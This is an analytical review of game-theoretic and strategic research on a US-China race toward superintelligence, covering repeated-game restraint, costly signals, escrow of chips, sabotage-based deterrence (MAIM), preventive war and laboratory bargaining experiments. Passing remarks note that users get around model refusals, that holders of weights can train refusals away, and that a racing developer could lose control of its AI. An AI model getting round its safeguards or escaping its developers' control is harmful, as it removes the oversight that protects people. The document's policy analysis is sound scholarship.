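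Restraint is easier in the RAND model when the game is repeated. In each round, either AGI arrives and the game ends, or it does not and the countries collect the ordinary returns from AI. The countries can agree to hold back until one of them accelerates, and to race in every round after that. For example, a country might earn 2 in a round without AGI if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 3 if it races alone. With these returns and the numbers from the prisoner's dilemma above, countries that would certainly race in a single round can sustain restraint as long as the chance of AGI arriving in the next round is below about 74 percent.

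That figure is generous because the model assumes that each country sees immediately when the other cheats. The model also holds the chance of AGI constant. If both countries expect that chance to rise until restraint must break down, restraint may break down much earlier, because the threat of future punishment loses its force.

A second RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), is more pessimistic about repeated play. In its model, the United States and China choose between cooperating and sabotaging each other. Cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike, each of which makes the situation less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks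 that build up over time and threaten everyone, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

Root starts from a prisoner's dilemma, so the mutual sabotage follows from the choice of game. Root's disagreement with Abraham and colleagues about repeated play is more informative. Repeated play supports restraint only if a country that cheats can expect to be punished later, and a country that has just acquired a wonder weapon may not expect that. The two countries in Root's model also carry out their sabotage, at a loss to themselves, whereas supporters of MAIM hope that the threat alone will be enough.

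### Leaders that can afford to wait

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is more encouraging for advocates of a lead. The paper argues that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one. In its model, each state either pauses or races, and a racer that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI. The harm from losing control, C, is expressed as a multiple of the benefit of a safe win.

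Their formulas imply that mutual racing between two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest is stable until C reaches about 8.9. If one state has a lead large enough to win 88 percent of the time when both behave alike, mutual racing is stable only up to a C of about 1.4. Above that, the leader would rather pause even if its rival races.

If the leader has paused, racing raises the follower's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent, and the follower will race as long as C is below about 3.6. An equal rival would race only if C were below 1.6. Falling behind therefore makes a state more willing to race in this model, whereas in the spending contest it discourages effort. This is because racing uses up no money here and an unsafe project does harm only if it wins, so a state that will probably lose has little to fear from racing recklessly.

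The follower's choice also depends on what it expects from defeat. If C is 3 and the winner takes everything, the leader pauses and the follower races. If the loser of a safe race instead keeps 30 percent of the value of winning, the follower's threshold falls to about 2.2, and both pause. In this example, the leader gets a mutual pause by being less threatening, without changing its lead. But Roussel and colleagues assume the choice is made only once, and a leader might not stay paused after watching a rival close the gap for a year.

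In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that continuously adjust how fast they develop AI. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a fixed rate g, measured as a fraction of the top speed of AI development. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

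If the rate of disaster is a constant λ whenever AI is ahead of safety, the outcome depends on two thresholds:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown to the pace of safety research.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, a joint slowdown and a race are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, a race at full speed in all circumstances is no longer an equilibrium, but the slowdown is.

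With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. More intense rivalry (a higher β) lowers the smaller threshold, so a joint slowdown becomes possible at lower levels of risk. This is nearly the reverse of what Armstrong and colleagues found about enmity. When two equal firms' progress largely cancels out, they gain little from racing and so give up little by agreeing to slow down.

In the slowdown equilibrium, a firm that is behind still races to catch up, and the leader may wait for it. The follower's racing adds no danger, because only the most advanced AI can cause the disaster, so it does not mean that restraint has failed. If safety research is too far behind, however, the leader races on instead of waiting. A leader that wants a monopoly would not wait in any case, since waiting would give away its lead.

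Secrecy makes the slowdown harder to sustain. If rivals learn of a firm's progress only after six months, and firms doing safety research advance at half of top speed, a firm that cheats can build up a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, the slowdown survives only if the delay in learning of a rival's progress is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten this delay.

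Openness does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that cannot restart once they have stopped. Each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster, which is certain to come. If trust is high, two rational firms almost always stop. At intermediate levels of trust, either outcome is possible, and better monitoring can at first make an early stop harder, because each firm is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop. A government that has publicly promised to win whatever the consequences is hard to distinguish from the type that never stops, so its rivals have little reason to stop first.

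## Signalling theory: whether the leader can reassure its rivals

A leader with no hostile plans could promise to leave its rivals alone, and if they believed the promise, it would remove much of the danger of preventive war. But a leader planning conquest would make the same promise.

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could make its reassurances believable. They use "trampling" to mean using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival, and "restraint" to mean a decision not to trample even when it would be easy. Restraint is compatible with a bid for AI monopoly, because the leader can seek sole control while promising only to spare its rivals. They argue that restraint would serve American interests, since a war with a near-equal would harm the United States more than the ability to trample that rival would benefit it. They note that during the Cold War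 the United States sometimes arranged its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a war.

They see two main obstacles. The power-shift problem is that a promise made today has to bind a government that may later be far stronger and richer. A penalty of $100 billion would hurt the United States now, but might be trivial once AI had multiplied its economy. The type-shift problem is that intentions can change. Elections bring in new leaders, and the same leaders may want different things once dominance is within reach. No official has held that much power, so nobody has a relevant track record. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home, who would have little reason to honour a predecessor's promises.

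The government would probably have to reassure rivals about private companies too. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo became superhuman at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest cite.

### Four kinds of costly signal

A leader can offer reassurances it doesn't mean, so theorists look for costly signals. Patell and Guest use the political scientist Kai Quek's classification of these signals, which is based on when the leader incurs the cost and whether its later conduct affects that cost.

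| Signal | When the leader pays | Effect of its later conduct | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk cost | Now | None | Mobilizing troops |
| Installment cost | Later | None | Maintaining a base in an ally's country |
| Reducible cost | Now | It gets something back if it keeps its word | Leaving valuable assets with a third party |

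Signalling theory was originally developed to explain signals of a willingness to fight, such as mobilized troops and foreign bases. Signalling restraint is harder, as an example based on the model in Patell and Guest's appendices shows. The example's numbers are only illustrative.

Suppose each side would lose 20 in a preventive war. If the leader gains a decisive advantage and tramples its rival, the rival loses 100. An aggressive leader would gain 60 by doing this, and a restrained leader would gain nothing. If there is no war and no trampling, both sides get 0. The rival attacks if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 20 percent, because its expected loss from waiting would then be more than 20. It initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the leader is aggressive, so without a signal it attacks.

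First, suppose the leader tries to show goodwill with a sunk cost of 10. A restrained leader would pay 10 to avoid a war that costs 20. An aggressive leader would also pay, because it could then dominate its rival for a net gain of 50. The rival therefore learns nothing from the payment and attacks anyway. A larger payment doesn't help, because an aggressive leader would pay up to 80 to gain 60 instead of losing 20, while a restrained leader would pay no more than 20. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the leader owes them whatever it does.

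Now suppose the leader deposits assets worth 70 with a third party, which will keep them if the leader tramples its rival. An aggressive leader would gain 60 by trampling but lose 70, so it holds back. The rival still doesn't know which kind of leader it faces, but it does not attack, because neither kind would trample it. A public promise would work equally well if the leader would lose 70 by breaking it.

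The power-shift problem is that dominance may turn out to be worth 600 instead of 60, which would make a deposit of 70 useless. The penalty for breaking a public promise might also shrink. American voters may not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seems to benefit. Other governments punish a broken promise in their later dealings with the country that broke it, but a dominant country could ignore them. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, because ruling as a tyrant is less attractive than leading a prosperous world, but they think it is probably too small to convince rivals on its own. Survey experiments they cite suggest that a reputation for restraint makes assurances more believable. Even so, Soviet leaders did not believe President Ronald Reagan's offer to share missile defences.

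The same example illustrates the type-shift problem. Suppose the rival is certain that the leader is restrained today but thinks it may become aggressive later. The rival attacks if it thinks the chance of that change is above 20 percent. Patell and Guest conclude that changing intentions can undermine even a leader's attempt to tie its own hands. In their model, though, a penalty of 70 would deter a leader that became aggressive just as well as one that had been aggressive all along. The signal would fail only if the new leaders valued dominance at more than 70 or could escape the penalty.

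The model is also too optimistic in assuming that a rival loses nothing by living beside an all-powerful neighbour that spares it. In Fearon's account, a declining state fights over the terms of the peace. If the rival in the example would lose 25 under those terms, it would attack even a leader that it fully trusted not to trample it. To reassure the rival, the leader would have to promise something about future bargains as well as the rival's survival.

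### Removing the option to attack

The most thorough reassurance would be to make trampling impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. A government could guarantee that its AI systems lack certain abilities, such as designing decisive weapons or carrying out crippling cyberattacks, or that they would refuse to use those abilities even if the government ordered them to.

Neither guarantee is possible today. Dangerous abilities tend to emerge as AI becomes more capable in general, so developers would have to find and suppress them. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is unreliable because users keep finding ways around the refusals. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can cheaply train the refusals away. A rival would therefore have to check that the original model was safe and that nobody had altered it since.

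A rival would also have to check that the United States had no secret model. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI systems are much harder to count than planes or missiles. Ruling out a hidden system might require tracking a large share of the country's computing power, and the United States would worry that inspectors might learn how to build a better model.

Even a fully verified model could produce dangerous inventions. A system that refused to design weapons might still discover a better battery, which the army could put in attack drones without further help from the AI. Preventing this would mean giving up a lot of useful research.

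Successor models are a further difficulty, because an AI that respects other countries' sovereignty might help to build one that does not. To prevent this, each generation would have to refuse to work on any successor that lacked the same guarantee. Patell and Guest warn that this would deliberately make the AI's goals hard to change, when the ability to correct them is an important protection against accidents. The same technique could also make bad principles permanent.

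Rendall and colleagues mention a more hopeful possibility, that AGI could itself help countries make binding commitments. That help may come too late, because a rival that fears AGI has to decide before the leader has it whether to attack.

### What the United States could do

Patell and Guest suggest that AI companies write respect for sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that define how they want their models to behave. The wording could echo commitments the United States has already made in the UN Charter. The clause would be easy to add, but the developer could delete it, and rivals would wonder whether the armed forces used a version without it. Patell and Guest therefore also propose public procedures for changing the specification, and audits whenever someone removes a guarantee.

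Congress could make a surprise attack harder to order, though older legal definitions assume human soldiers. A 2014 bill on war powers would have covered combat operations "involving members of the armed forces lasting more than a week", but an AI-enabled first strike might involve no troops and end within hours. Patell and Guest also suggest closing the exceptions that let a president tell only a few members of Congress about covert action, and let the Pentagon do the same with its most secret weapons programs.

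Their escrow proposal is closest to the deposit in the example. The United States could keep many AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it trampled a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Because the United States could use the chips in the meantime, the deposit could last indefinitely. A deposit with a return date would only encourage an aggressive leader to wait. An aggressive United States might try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

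Keeping the deposit large enough is a more serious problem. Chips lose value within a few years, and forfeiting them might matter little to a leader whose AI was designing much better ones. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts. AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, also puts computing power at risk, through a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction". In that scenario, however, countries delay superintelligence until 2040, while Patell and Guest's escrow would let the leader go ahead.

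Two other proposals are more speculative. "Active shields" are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Their owner would have a reason to fake an attack, and an enemy would have a reason to hide a real one. A weapon that shuts down when it crosses a certain border would be harder to fool, because it only has to detect its own location. "Automatic degradation" would disable important American assets, such as the power supply to military data centres, if sensors detected an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a loosely similar provision, under which UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A false alarm in a system that disabled weapons could leave an innocent country defenceless. Patell and Guest themselves think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits today.

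### When rivals are unsure

Reassurance is much easier if rivals doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, or that the United States is close to one. In the example, a rival that is certain the leader will get a decisive advantage attacks unless it sees a less than 20 percent chance that the leader is aggressive. If the rival thinks the leader has only a 25 percent chance of getting that advantage, it can tolerate an 80 percent chance that the leader is aggressive, because the combined chance of facing an aggressive leader with a decisive advantage is still only 20 percent. The leader then needs only a fairly weak signal. Patell and Guest add that if rivals expect to catch up eventually, the reassurance has to last only until they do.

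The rival's doubts that the leader will gain a decisive advantage may not last either. If AI progress raised the rival's estimate of that chance from 25 to 50 percent, its suspicion of the leader's motives would have to fall below 40 percent for it to be reassured. Some signals would also weaken the doubts. Special rules for AI-derived weapons, for example, might suggest that such weapons are coming. Suppose these rules lowered the rival's estimate that the leader is aggressive from 90 to 70 percent, but raised its estimate of a decisive advantage from 25 to 40 percent. Its estimated chance of being trampled would rise from 22.5 to 28 percent. Patell and Guest acknowledge this risk but expect the benefits to be larger, because they think such rules would be only weak evidence of a coming decisive advantage.

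### Relying on resilience

Researchers at RAND have proposed strategies that depend less on trust. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr, 2026) offers "Resilient Equilibrium" as an alternative to MAIM, which Mazarr considers neither credible nor stable. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. Mazarr thinks the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so the United States would also watch Chinese progress closely, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its society and AI infrastructure hard to cripple. It would disperse and harden its data centres and keep the ability to retaliate.

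Mazarr expects superintelligence to develop in many small steps, and much faster in some fields than in others, so no single moment would let one country dominate. If so, preventive war is unlikely in Fearon's model too. Mazarr concedes that a clear threshold could change leaders' calculations, though he thinks his strategy would soften the shock.

Making AI infrastructure more resilient can also make it harder to reassure rivals. Mazarr recommends hiding parts of the infrastructure to protect it from attack, but a foreclosure guarantee requires rivals to be confident that nothing is hidden. Hardening data centres discourages attacks once the work is finished, because a strike is less likely to succeed, but while the work is under way a frightened rival might strike before it loses the chance.

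In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also draw on the Cold War. They want the United States to protect its AI industry from disruption and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster however the race goes, rather than to win or slow it.

Both strategies mainly protect the United States, but a leader's rival needs protection from the leader. If China made its own nuclear forces and computer networks harder to defeat, it would have less to fear from an American lead. In the example, if the rival stood to lose 40 instead of 100 by being trampled, it could tolerate a 50 percent chance of being trampled instead of 20 percent. An American government that wanted to reassure China would therefore have reason to welcome some Chinese defences, but one that wanted an AI monopoly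 would try to overcome them.

A later RAND strategy, summarized in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), treats as open questions whether a decisive advantage is possible and whether restraint is feasible. It recommends that the United States spend money now to keep its options open, including on technology to verify possible agreements. One of the options it considers is American dominance. Keeping that option may be prudent, but it does not reassure rivals, because a leader ties its hands only by giving up options.

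## Strategic analysis: whether a commanding lead deters or provokes

Advocates of a commanding lead believe that America's options keep the peace, so they see little reason to give them up. In their view, a rival will not start a war it cannot win, and a leader that is far ahead can be careful without losing its lead.

### The case for a commanding lead

Katzke and Futerman quote Aschenbrenner's 2024 prediction that states with superintelligence would have "complete dominance" over those without it. Aschenbrenner also planned to use part of the American lead to work on safety, assuming that the lead would be large.

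Two years later, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) compared two scenarios for the American lead. In the better one, the United States closes the loopholes in its chip export controls and stops Chinese companies from copying American models, and by 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the worse one, Chinese models are only a few months behind, as they are now, and China puts them to use faster. Anthropic argues that a race this close would push companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It expects a wide lead to give Washington leverage over Beijing, including on AI safety, and to be "a powerful deterrent to aggression".

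Anthropic would profit from rules that hold back its Chinese competitors, but its claim about close races has support elsewhere. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, notes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind may all relax their safeguards under their safety policies if others do. He adds that outside testing before a release had shrunk to days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for months.

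*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in September 2026 because AI had begun to speed up its own development. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he would have democracies slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. If China keeps going at full speed, a seven-month lead allows at most seven months of delay, whether the leader stops for seven months or works at half speed for 14. Without Chinese cooperation, Amodei's extra year or two would therefore require a lead about as long as the one his company recommends.

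Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far more than any likely lead could provide, so a deal with China is probably necessary. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the American advantage lies less in being months ahead than in having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and that the United States might lose little by slowing down. That would make restraint easier for Washington but not necessarily more reassuring to Beijing, since with that much computing power the United States could speed up again at any time.

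The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a different argument for speed in her chapter of the RAND collection. She thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when nobody knows how far their rivals have got, and that a long wait gives governments more chances to misjudge each other. Her precedent is 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AGI might then ease tensions by helping leaders predict how an adversary would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

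Kreps's argument does not really support monopoly, because it assumes that governments can follow each other's progress, for example through published test results and the amount of computing power in use. A state seeking sole control would have good reasons to hide both. Her precedent is also awkward, because those crises happened after the atomic bomb had arrived. Governments already knew such a weapon was possible, but there was still plenty of doubt about how many each side had and when it would use them.

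### Why a deterrent may not deter a frightened rival

In Fearon's model, a declining state weighs war against the peace it can expect if it waits. A growing American lead makes both options worse for a rival, and whether the lead deters or provokes depends on which option worsens faster. If a shift in power is expected but has not yet happened, the rival's prospects in peace may collapse while attacking would be little worse for it than before.

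Anthropic does not address this. In its scenarios, China responds to American controls by smuggling chips, renting computing power abroad and copying models, but never uses force. The paper quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst's reaction to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. The analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. Anthropic presents this as a wake-up call for American policymakers, but it is also evidence of how the American lead looks from China. Bauschard, who agrees that the United States can't simply stop, warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window".

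Katzke and Futerman argue that the reasons for racing are also reasons for attacking. They add that the extremely fast progress needed for a decisive advantage would make developers more likely to lose control of the AI. Even if a state avoided war and kept control, whoever ran the superintelligence would have enormous power at home. They conclude that a successful American project would probably undermine the democracy it was meant to defend.

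This argument applies only to people who hold particular premises, and they can avoid its conclusion by giving one up. Anthropic partly does so. It dislikes the word "race" because the word suggests a finish line, and it expects a continuing contest for advantage. Katzke and Futerman also distinguish a general technological lead from a race to superintelligence, and object only to the race. But the Leviathan argument depends on the lead becoming decisive. If rivals can still resist, they have less reason to obey, even though they also have less reason to strike first.

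Advocates sometimes combine the pursuit of a commanding lead with an offer to include other countries. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that a country even three years behind in AI might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing American Marines from the Second World War. He proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members, deny them to adversaries and "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world eventually would. This is more reassuring than permanent exclusion, but members would have to reject AI-powered repression, which the Chinese government may well see as a demand to change how it rules.

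Rendall and colleagues describe ways in which a race could lead to war even if nobody decided on a preventive attack:

- Faster automation of the armed forces leaves less time to think in a crisis, and a weaker state that is losing ground might hand over nuclear launch decisions to machines. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent.
- AI makes the balance of power hard to judge, so both sides might go to war expecting to win. One of them might not know that its enemy had already broken into its computer networks.
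- Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its disputed status could already draw China and the United States into war.

None of these dangers requires anyone to believe in superintelligence. But they are dangers of AI competition in general, and a declared bid for monopoly would add to them mainly by speeding up the race. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence but might start if American talk of a race convinces it that it must.

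### MAIM and its critics

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, accept that a bid for an AI monopoly would provoke rivals, but think this could keep the peace. They argue that a state racing for dominance threatens every other state, because it could lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and gain power over its rivals. They expect rivals to threaten to sabotage the project, which would deter the leader from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

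A leader's promise not to conquer anyone does not reassure a rival about the first of these dangers, because the rival can believe the promise and still expect the leader to lose control of its AI.

Sabotage could range from covert operations that spoil training runs to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think that sabotage is relatively easy and that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the situation of the leading AI powers. To keep that situation stable, they want governments to tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and make activity inside them more transparent. They still want the United States to compete, and recommend that it build advanced chips at home and adopt AI in its armed forces. This raises the problem of how a rival can tell vigorous competition from a bid for monopoly.

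Mutual assured destruction discourages a government from using weapons that both sides already have, and a large missile launch is hard to mistake for routine activity. MAIM would instead have to discourage a government from acquiring a new capability. Three 2025 publications criticize the proposal: *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr; *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney; and *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their main objections are that MAIM has no clear threshold for sabotage, that rivals may not notice when a project crosses one, and that sabotage may not stop the project.

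These objections matter more in combination. If a rival has a 70 percent chance of recognizing a bid, a 50 percent chance of acting if it does, and a 50 percent chance of stopping the bid if it acts, the bid fails only 17.5 percent of the time. A leader that cared only about expected gains would then go ahead unless the loss from failure were at least 4.7 times the gain from success. If the loss and gain were equal, and the three probabilities were equal to one another, each would have to be about 80 percent to deter the leader.

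In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to the critics that deterrence can work without a precise threshold, and that governments could settle on one, such as the point at which AI takes over AI research completely. Events since then make that line look blurry. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI's growing ability to build its successors had been speeding up progress drastically since about the summer. A foreign intelligence service trying to identify when this began would have found only a gradual change. Hendrycks and colleagues had already listed defining thresholds and watching rival projects among the "wicked problems" of deterrence, which are open-ended and have no technical fix. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggests a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little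 human involvement. This might help, because a limit written into law would at least give a rival something definite to watch for.

On visibility, Hendrycks and Khoja answer that AI companies are poor at keeping secrets. They are probably right for now. Brundage cites RAND experts who found that the leading companies were years away from reliably defending themselves against sophisticated state attackers. But a rival that can get into a company's systems can also steal its models, and might prefer stealing them to destroying them. Visibility may also get worse when it matters most, because a government making a serious bid would tighten security first.

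Proponents of deterrence by sabotage argue that an AI project depends on large, expensive and fragile facilities, and that sabotage doesn't have to succeed every time to make a bid unattractive. This is plausible for physical attacks but less so for cyberattacks, which a well-prepared company could recover from. The most effective attacks are also the most likely to start a war. Covert sabotage may also fail to deter, because the owners of a training run that fails mysteriously may blame a software bug and never learn that they crossed a line.

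A threat to sabotage a bid for AI monopoly also works only if states that make no bid are left alone. If rivals cannot distinguish a bid from ordinary research, they may attack both, and the leader then gains nothing by holding back. Hendrycks and Khoja's broader defence is that the alternatives to MAIM are worse. But if the critics are right about sabotage, a rival that fears American dominance has no limited way to prevent it, and must choose between accepting it and starting a much larger conflict.

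### How likely a preventive attack is

In a RAND paper, Burdette and Demelash argue that leaders would launch a preventive attack only if they held several beliefs at once. They would have to expect a large and lasting shift in power. They would have to think that an attack would delay the rival enough to be worthwhile, and that they could bear the consequences, including retaliation. And they would have to think that the alternatives, such as catching up or stealing the technology, would not work. Burdette and Demelash judge such an attack unlikely in most cases because these beliefs rarely occur together. The risk is highest when leaders are convinced that a rival will soon have a lasting monopoly on AGI that brings explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and see only a short time in which to stop it.

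A declared bid for AI monopoly affects some of these beliefs more than others. Rivals can see from it that the leader is aiming for a large and lasting advantage, and if the leader also denies them chips, catching up looks less realistic. But the bid doesn't reduce the losses a rival would expect from attacking or make an attack more effective. A bid can therefore make war considerably more likely while still leaving it improbable.

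In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller groups the leader's options for avoiding an attack into three kinds: protecting its facilities, threatening retaliation, and offering rivals something better than an attack. He points out that threats work badly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish. A leader that relies mainly on retaliation is therefore best protected against open attack, which its rivals are least likely to choose.

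### The underlying disagreements

No state has ever been close to a monopoly on superintelligence, so nobody has data on how rivals would respond. Katzke and Futerman use careful reasoning to expose contradictions, and Burdette and Demelash use it to identify which beliefs would make an attack tempting. Such reasoning cannot establish how likely leaders are to hold those beliefs or act on them. Agreement among the experts would not be very strong evidence, because most of them reason from the same few nuclear precedents.

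Much of the dispute comes down to what a rival government would believe:

| What the rival believes | Its most likely response |
|---|---|
| Progress will be gradual | Race, copy the technology and bargain |
| A sudden shift is possible but not close | Watch carefully and invest in keeping up |
| A sudden shift is close, but its nuclear forces would survive | Steal the technology or sabotage it covertly |
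| A sudden shift is close and would disarm it | Consider an open attack |

Mazarr expects something like the first row, and Anthropic's description of a continuing contest also fits that row. Katzke and Futerman's premises lead to the last row.

Experts disagree widely about timing, so governments probably will too. In the same 2025 collection, Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. A government that agrees with Kreps has no reason to take great risks soon. But it might change its mind quickly if American AI began producing obvious military breakthroughs, and would then have little time to find a peaceful response.

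Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of superiority over nuclear-armed adversaries. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries with cyberweapons or drones even though their nuclear deterrents still worked. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could launch a first strike and escape retaliation.

Fearon doubts that anyone could rely on such a strike. The defender can use decoys, move its forces at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. The attacker cannot rehearse against the defender's actual forces. If a country has 20 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only 36 percent. If the chance for each launcher is 99 percent, the chance of destroying all 20 rises to 82 percent, but for a country with 100 launchers it is only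 37 percent.

These figures assume that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. A superintelligence might look for a single weakness that would disable all of them, such as a flaw in the system that transmits launch orders. Rendall and colleagues object that Fearon seems to discount superintelligence because it is hard to conceive of, which does not make it improbable. That objection is fair, but it does not explain how a disarming strike would work. The leading state would have to risk its cities on an AI's assurance that an untested plan would work perfectly the first time.

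The rival has to worry about much less likely possibilities than the leader does. It may think a disarming strike has only a one-in-ten chance of ever becoming feasible and still find that risk intolerable. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis. Nuclear weapons therefore probably discourage deliberate preventive war more reliably than they prevent a panicked decision during a confrontation over something else.

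If Fearon is right, a bid for monopoly is less likely to cause a great-power war, but it is also much less worth making. A leader that could not disarm China or Russia could become far richer than either and win many disputes short of war, but it could not frighten them into submission. The Leviathan argument works only if nuclear deterrence fails, and the prospect of that failure would give nuclear-armed rivals the most reason to attack beforehand.

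## Experiments and war games

Political scientists and economists have tested the logic of preventive war in laboratory and survey experiments, mostly with university students playing for small sums of money. The experiments described here do not involve AI, but they can show whether people fight when a partner is about to grow stronger, as Fearon's inequality predicts, and whether promises or conversation keep them from fighting.

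### Bargaining with a partner who is about to grow stronger

In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley had 72 students play a version of Fearon's game in pairs. One player offered the other a share of a dollar. If the other refused, both paid 20 cents, the cost of war, and a lottery decided who would own the dollar in that period and every later one. The player making the offers had a 30 percent chance of winning the lottery in the first period and 70 percent from then on. After each period the game continued with a fixed probability, which served as the discount factor δ. This probability was 0.7 for half the students and 0.3 for the rest.

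When the game was likely to continue, fighting at once was worth $2.13 on average to the declining player. Accepting even the whole first dollar from the partner was worth only $1.56, so the declining player should always have fought. When the game was likely to end soon, the declining player should have accepted any offer of at least 73 cents, and the partner should have offered that much, so neither should have fought.

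The students were much less consistent than this. After some practice, declining players fought 63 percent of the time when the game was likely to continue and 51 percent when it was not, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in 12. Low offers caused some of the unpredicted fighting. When the game was likely to end soon, partners offered only 63 cents on average, low enough that declining players should refuse under the model. When offered 70 cents or more, declining players fought 61 percent of the time if the game was likely to continue and 35 percent if it was not, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance.

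These figures come from the students' second run through the experiment. In the first run, declining players in the two groups fought 54 and 55 percent of the time, although the groups already differed when offers were generous. A government facing a rival close to superintelligence would not get a practice run, but it would have advisers, and Tingley thinks people used to dealing with shifts in power might behave more as the model predicts. In a separate test, students who had just heard a lecture on repeated games refused first offers about 9 percentage points more often than students who had not, but the margin of error ran from 5 points less often to 25 points more.

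*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) used a simpler game with 470 students in Nanjing. Two players divide 10 tokens in each of two stages. The declining player can accept the rising player's offer or fight for all 20 tokens, and usually has an 80 percent chance of winning in the first stage but only 30 percent in the second. A rising player that reaches the second stage has little reason to offer anything, so the most it can credibly offer is the first 10 tokens. Only the declining player can start a war, so it never has to fear being attacked.

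Abbink and colleagues varied the cost of war and the declining player's chance of winning at the start:

| Cost of war (tokens) | Chance of winning now | Average return from fighting now | Prediction | Fought, all offers | Fought when offered all 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 15 | Always fight | 72% | 65% |
| 5 | 80% | 11 | Always fight | 57% | 47% |
| 5 | 70% | 9 | Never fight | 41% | 25% |
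| 9 | 80% | 7 | Never fight | 27% | 8% |

The model gets the direction right in every row, but the frequency of war rises steadily with the return from fighting, without the sharp switch from peace to war that the model predicts. In the second row, students split almost evenly, which is unsurprising because fighting pays only one token (about three US cents) more than the best possible offer. The bargaining model's thresholds for preventive war are therefore better read as points around which an attack becomes more likely than as lines that no government would cross by mistake.

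Some students fought when it was clearly against their interests. With a war cost of 9 tokens, an offer of 7 should have been enough to prevent war, but declining players often refused anything less than all 10. Abbink and colleagues suggest that declining players were willing to lose tokens to teach the rising player a lesson. This seems to have worked, because rising players learned to offer everything and war almost disappeared in the later rounds.

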